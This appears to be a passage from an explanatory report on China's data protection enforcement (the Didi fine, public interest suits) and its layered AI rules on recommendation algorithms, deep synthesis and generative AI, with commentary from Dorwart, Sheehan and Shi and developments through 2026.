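The Didi case shows how much more regulators can do to a large company. In their 2021 article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Dorwart and Zanfir-Fortuna predicted, based on the early measures against Didi, that China's data laws would "likely not be a paper tiger". They also thought the authorities were using data protection for wider purposes, such as encouraging technology companies to list in Hong Kong or Shanghai instead of New York.

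The first prediction was right. On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), more than 4% of its annual revenue according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). The CAC also fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan each. Inside Privacy's *China Imposes $1.2 Billion Fine for Data Violations* (2022) reports that the CAC found 16 violations, including the collection of screenshots from passengers' photo albums. By the time of the fines, Didi had lost almost 80% of its value and left the New York Stock Exchange.

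The second is harder to confirm because the CAC did not mention the share listing when it announced the fine. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2022), Mingli Shi points out that the case began as a cybersecurity review but ended mainly as a privacy case, and that the PIPL allows much higher fines than the other two data laws. In *The Didi Case and the Party's Influence over Data Enforcement*, Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the CAC used the new privacy law to punish cybersecurity violations. Zhang also objects that the CAC seems to have punished conduct going back seven years, although the PIPL had been in force for less than a year.

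Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School, also writing for DigiChina, criticises the CAC for not publishing a detailed decision or explaining how it calculated the fine. The Hangzhou courts gave fuller reasons for awarding Guo 1,038 yuan. Passengers received no compensation from the fine, because fines go to the state.

### Courts and regulators up to 2026

Public interest suits have grown much as Dorwart expected. They make up most litigation over personal information, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), and prosecutors handled more than 6,300 cases in 2023. Article 70 of the PIPL now gives these suits a clear legal basis when a violation affects many people. But prosecutors are state officials who decide whom to sue, so these cases do not show that individuals can enforce their own rights.

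Individuals still win some cases, including against companies. The same guide describes a customer who sued a hotel for using personal information without separate consent. The court ordered the hotel to pay compensation, delete the information and apologise, which is more than Guo obtained. In 2026 a Communist Party body, the Office of the Law-Based Governance Commission of the CPC Beijing Municipal Committee, published 46 model cases on technology law in *科技法治典型案例集*. Their subjects include data rights and unequal treatment by platforms' algorithms. Experts selected the cases, so the collection is better evidence of what officials want to encourage than of how often people win.

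Regulators have also become more active. According to Chambers, the police investigated and resolved over 7,000 cases of personal information infringement in a 2024 campaign. In March 2025, four national authorities announced a joint series of data protection campaigns. Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, identifies three priorities for 2026: transfers abroad, data collection by mobile apps and the software built into them, and security incidents.

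Kuaishou, which had settled with prosecutors in 2021, received a much harsher penalty from Beijing's internet regulator in February 2026. The regulator fined it 119.1 million yuan for not promptly dealing with obscene videos that flooded its livestreams on the night of 22 December 2025, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026). MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026) reports that the regulator relied on the Cybersecurity Law and the general law on administrative penalties, not the PIPL. The case supports Dorwart's view of who disciplines large platforms, but it was about security and content, not people's data rights.

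Regulators have also begun to act against smaller businesses, though Dorwart expected courts to do most of this. In the September 2026 case that HexCode described, regulators enforced the PIPL's article on cameras in public places against a property company, whereas Gu Cheng had to sue his property company himself.

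## How does Dorwart think China's AI rules fit together?

Dorwart sees China's AI rules as narrow measures for particular technologies that work alongside a broader body of data law. A general AI law would add a risk-based system, and Dorwart expects companies to take on some of its duties easily and struggle with others. Dorwart gave this view in a signed August 2023 comment on a draft AI law written by Chinese scholars.

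Dorwart is not known to have signed an article on any of the three existing AI rules. James Gong alone signed Bird & Bird's July 2023 note on generative AI, and no byline credits Dorwart with the firm's later note on AI governance.

### The recommendation provisions

According to DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the recommendation provisions apply to algorithms that personalise, rank, filter or generate content, and to those that assign work, such as a food delivery app's dispatch system.

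Users must be able to switch off recommendations or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics. They can also delete the tags a service uses to describe their interests. Article 21 bans unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. Article 24 of the PIPL already contained similar rules on personalisation and prices, but control over tags was new.

That control may have little effect in practice. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner of Georgetown University points out that tags are only a small part of how Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, chooses videos. How long someone watches and which links they click matter at least as much, so a user could delete every tag and still get much the same feed.

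The provisions also created the algorithm filing system, which later rules reuse. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which the provisions do not define. Within 10 working days of starting a service, the provider must submit information such as the type of algorithm, where it will be used and a self-assessment report. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. Formally, the regulator only checks that no documents are missing and does not approve the algorithm. These providers must also carry out a security assessment.

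Fines under the provisions run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The 2021 draft had a maximum of 30,000 yuan, which Rogier Creemers of Leiden University called minimal for companies with billions in turnover. But the provisions' fines apply only where no higher law sets its own penalty, so a company that also breaks the PIPL risks far larger fines.

### The deep synthesis provisions

"Deep synthesis" means using techniques such as deep learning to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has a full translation.

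The rules require two kinds of marking. Providers must attach a technical mark to everything their users produce, without interfering with normal use. They must also add a conspicuous label if the content could mislead the public, for example a swapped face, a cloned voice or text from a chatbot that imitates a person. Nobody may remove the mark or the label.

Providers must verify users' real identities, review what users enter and what the system produces, and correct false information that spreads through the service. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their separate consent. App stores must check that a service has completed its security assessment and filing.

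Article 19 explicitly uses the filing system from the recommendation provisions, according to the translation by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. It also extends filing to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to providers.

### The Generative AI Measures and what changed from the draft

The third set of rules covers how companies build generative models as well as what the models produce. The final text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for any personal information in the data. If people label the data by hand, the provider must write clear rules for them and check samples of their work.

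Providers are responsible for generated content as if they had produced it themselves. The content must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not include material such as incitement to subversion, obscenity or harmful false information. If a provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

The April 2023 draft was stricter on many points, as a comparison with DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows:

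| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Excluded if the public has no access to the service |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure accuracy and diversity | Provider must take effective steps to improve them |
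| Security assessment | Every public service | Services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation |
| Users' real identity | Provider must ask for it | No provision |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban, but no collection of unnecessary personal information |
| Unacceptable output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
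| Fines set by the Measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Critics had objected to several of the draft's stricter provisions. In the DigiChina forum on the draft, Kimball Chen argued that a duty to be accurate would burden developers heavily because language models learn patterns, not truth. Toner expected Chinese developers to struggle to assemble large enough datasets under the draft's standards. She also noted that the draft's stated scope included research, although most of its articles addressed only providers. The final text resolves that contradiction and softens the standards for accuracy and training data, although Bird & Bird still advised providers in a July 2023 note to ensure that content is accurate and truthful.

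Some of the relaxations matter less than they appear to. The deep synthesis provisions still require identity checks, and they cover text as well as images. Companies that misuse personal information still face fines under the PIPL. The final Measures also impose duties that the draft lacked, including reporting illegal content to the authorities and signing service agreements with registered users. A new Article 20 lets the CAC have other authorities act against foreign services that break the rules.

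### The scholars' draft AI law and Dorwart's comment

In May 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards a general AI law. That August, a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a proposal for one. Dorwart was one of five specialists who responded in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*.

The draft's main tool is a "negative list" of AI activities that need a government permit, while other activities need only a filing. Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI and the lawyer Mingli Shi both describe the list as a permit system, and Dorwart says the draft has no list of prohibited applications. Another contributor, Johanna Costigan, describes the listed activities as off-limits. Zhou and Shi point out that the draft does not explain how to decide what goes on the list, so it's hard to tell how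 strict the law would be.

The draft also sets special duties for developers of foundation models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. These developers would need an independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, to oversee them and publish a yearly report. Other articles would require human control over AI, even when it operates autonomously.

Dorwart's comment focuses on how a general AI law would relate to existing rules in China and abroad. The draft often defers to regulations and technical standards already in force, such as those on recommendation systems and on labelling training data, so Dorwart expects the law to complement rather than replace the rules for particular technologies. The law would add a risk-based system in which some services need a licence and closer checks before release.

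Dorwart thinks companies could fit several of the new duties into their existing data protection work:

- explaining their AI systems in privacy policies;
- using one impact assessment for several purposes;
- keeping training logs alongside records of data handling;
- appointing staff responsible for both data protection and AI ethics;
- maintaining security measures and giving information to regulators.

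The draft's principles, such as explaining how products work and using fair training data, also resemble existing standards.

Dorwart also expects trouble because the draft and the PIPL define roles differently. The draft divides organisations into researchers, developers, providers and users of AI, while the PIPL distinguishes handlers from the contractors they entrust with data. Companies would have to match the two systems in their contracts before they could agree on who pays when something goes wrong. Overlapping filings and security assessments would also make it harder for multinational companies to run a single compliance programme.

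Dorwart's example of overlap is automated decision-making that harms individuals. China's stated goals for AI governance include limiting it, and the PIPL already has rules on it. "But to my knowledge, these have not been enforced," Dorwart adds. Regulators also had ways to act against algorithms outside the PIPL. In 2022 the CAC ordered its provincial offices to run a campaign to implement the recommendation provisions, according to DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022). An official could therefore have made a company offer an opt-out without citing the PIPL.

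Dorwart ends by asking how China will balance technological development, national security and individual rights, and how the CAC will share enforcement with the newly formed Data Bureau. Dorwart expected greater clarity "in the near future".

### One chatbot under four sets of rules

Companies did not have to wait for a general AI law to meet the overlaps that Dorwart describes. Suppose a company in China launches a free public chatbot. It trained the model partly on web pages containing personal information, and the chatbot uses people's past conversations to suggest articles and products. If the service has "public opinion properties", these are some of its duties:

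| Duty | PIPL | Recommendation provisions | Deep synthesis provisions | Generative AI Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a legal ground for personal information in training data | Yes | – | Yes, under data protection law | Yes |
| Let users refuse personalised suggestions | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Let users delete their interest tags | – | Yes | – | – |
| Verify users' real identities | – | – | Yes | – |
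| Label generated content that could mislead | – | – | Yes | Yes, under the deep synthesis provisions |
| File the algorithm | – | Yes | Yes, in the same system | Yes, in the same system |
| Carry out a security assessment | – | Yes | Yes, for new functions | Yes |
| Train and check the people who label training data | – | – | – | Yes |

Much of the repetition is harmless, because one legal ground can satisfy all three rules on training data and one opt-out button can satisfy both rules on personalised suggestions. This fits the view in Bird & Bird's note on AI governance that the data protection provisions in the AI rules essentially restate the PIPL. The firm treats content and algorithms as separate parts of the system, and most of the chatbot's additional duties come from those two parts.

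Filings and assessments are harder to combine. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a provider like this must file both its large language model and its algorithm with the CAC. Article 17 of the Generative AI Measures mentions only the algorithm filing, so a company that relied on the published text could miss the model filing. The PIPL also requires a separate assessment of how automated decisions affect individuals, which has a different purpose from a security assessment.

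Roles are harder to assign if the company rents its model from a supplier. Under the deep synthesis provisions, the supplier would probably be a technical supporter. Under the PIPL, it could be an entrusted person if it handles conversations only on the chatbot company's instructions. But under the Generative AI Measures, companies that offer services through programming interfaces are also providers, and providers are responsible as personal information handlers, so the supplier could be an entrusted person under the PIPL but a handler under the Measures. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum on the scholars' draft, criticises the Measures for grouping model developers with the companies that sell services built on their models. Chen thinks the scholars' draft divides responsibility more clearly, because developers would have to help providers explain and assess the models.

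### Matt Sheehan on regulating one technology at a time

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls China's approach "vertical" because each rule targets a particular use of AI. The EU's AI Act is more "horizontal", covering most uses in one law. Writing about the April 2023 draft, Sheehan says the vertical approach is precise because regulators can write a remedy for each specific problem.

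The drawback is that regulators must keep writing new rules, which Sheehan compares to whack-a-mole. The deep synthesis provisions already covered almost everything in the generative AI draft, which mainly changed the description of the technology and replaced "virtual scenes" with "code". Regulators had written the earlier rules with deepfakes in mind. Then ChatGPT became popular, Chinese companies rushed to build competitors, and the CAC wanted rules better suited to text.

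Sheehan argues in favour of this approach, saying the CAC could move quickly because it had already built tools such as algorithm filing. It could reuse the same system in each new rule and gain experience as it went. Sheehan concludes that the approach needs constant updating but can become faster and more sophisticated over time.

Sheehan focuses mainly on what works for regulators, while Dorwart considers what companies have to do. The chatbot example supports both perspectives. Reusing the filing system saved the CAC from designing a new one, but the company still has to work through four texts to find all its duties, and some of those texts use different names for the same business.

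### Mingli Shi on competing regulators

Even if a general AI law put the duties in one place, companies could still have to answer to many authorities. Mingli Shi describes this problem with a Chinese expression, "nine dragons governing water". To avoid it, the scholars' draft would create a National AI Office to coordinate supervision.

Shi doubts that a new AI office would be enough. The PIPL gave the CAC a coordinating role, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and other bodies still supervise parts of data protection. Shi argues that the office would need its own powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them, and that the law would have to limit the powers of existing agencies. Qiheng Chen also expects difficulty because those agencies already oversee matters such as competition and privacy, and the industries that use AI.

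The rules give some support to Shi's view that the agencies compete. The draft recommendation provisions put only the CAC in charge, but four authorities issued the final version, and seven issued the Generative AI Measures. Agencies can also issue rules jointly because they settled their differences beforehand, so the number of issuers alone doesn't prove that they compete.

China still had no dedicated AI regulator in mid-2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026). The CAC leads, the market regulator handles misleading claims about AI products, and the police deal with AI-enabled fraud. Health and financial regulators oversee AI in their own fields. Legal 500 considers this a coordinated system, but a deepfake advertisement for a fake medicine could still involve several of these authorities at once.

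### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Since Dorwart's comment, China has added more rules for particular uses of AI. *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China* (Bond and Ren, 2025) reports that the CAC and other departments issued labelling measures and a mandatory national standard on 14 March 2025, and that both took effect on 1 September. The measures build on the two kinds of marking in the deep synthesis provisions, a visible label and an identifier in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must now check for the identifier and notify users, even if another company's tool made the content.

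This resembles the process Sheehan described, in which regulators reuse an earlier tool and make it more specific. The chatbot company now has more detailed labelling instructions, but it also has to follow another text and a technical standard.

If the chatbot acts as a companion, it may face further rules. The CAC and four other agencies issued measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to the University of Cologne. The measures took effect in July and cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, guard against emotional dependence and protect children. The law firm Rimon (2026) also lists new measures on AI agents that July, and the authorities have proposed separate rules for digital virtual humans.

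Trial measures on AI ethics, in effect since March 2026, introduced part of the risk-based system that Dorwart expected from a general law. An organisation's own ethics committee reviews most AI activities, but some riskier ones may need review by outside experts. These include systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical situations. The expert review resembles the closer checks in the scholars' draft, but it is an ethics review rather than a general licensing system.

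Enforcement has also increased. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, covering missed filings, training data, labelling and false content. In June it opened a platform for public complaints. The targets Legal 500 lists come from several separate rules, so regulators can check a service against those rules together. The list does not include unfair automated decisions about individuals, the subject of Dorwart's remark on enforcement.

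The general AI law has made little visible progress. The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the authorities had published no official draft by mid-2026. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, which gives later rules a basis in statute. The article commits the state to supporting innovation and strengthening ethics and security supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

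Scholars have continued to offer proposals. Bird & Bird counted three expert drafts by March 2025, but their influence is hard to predict. Graham Webster, who edited the DigiChina forum, notes that little of the 2005 draft privacy law is visible in the PIPL.
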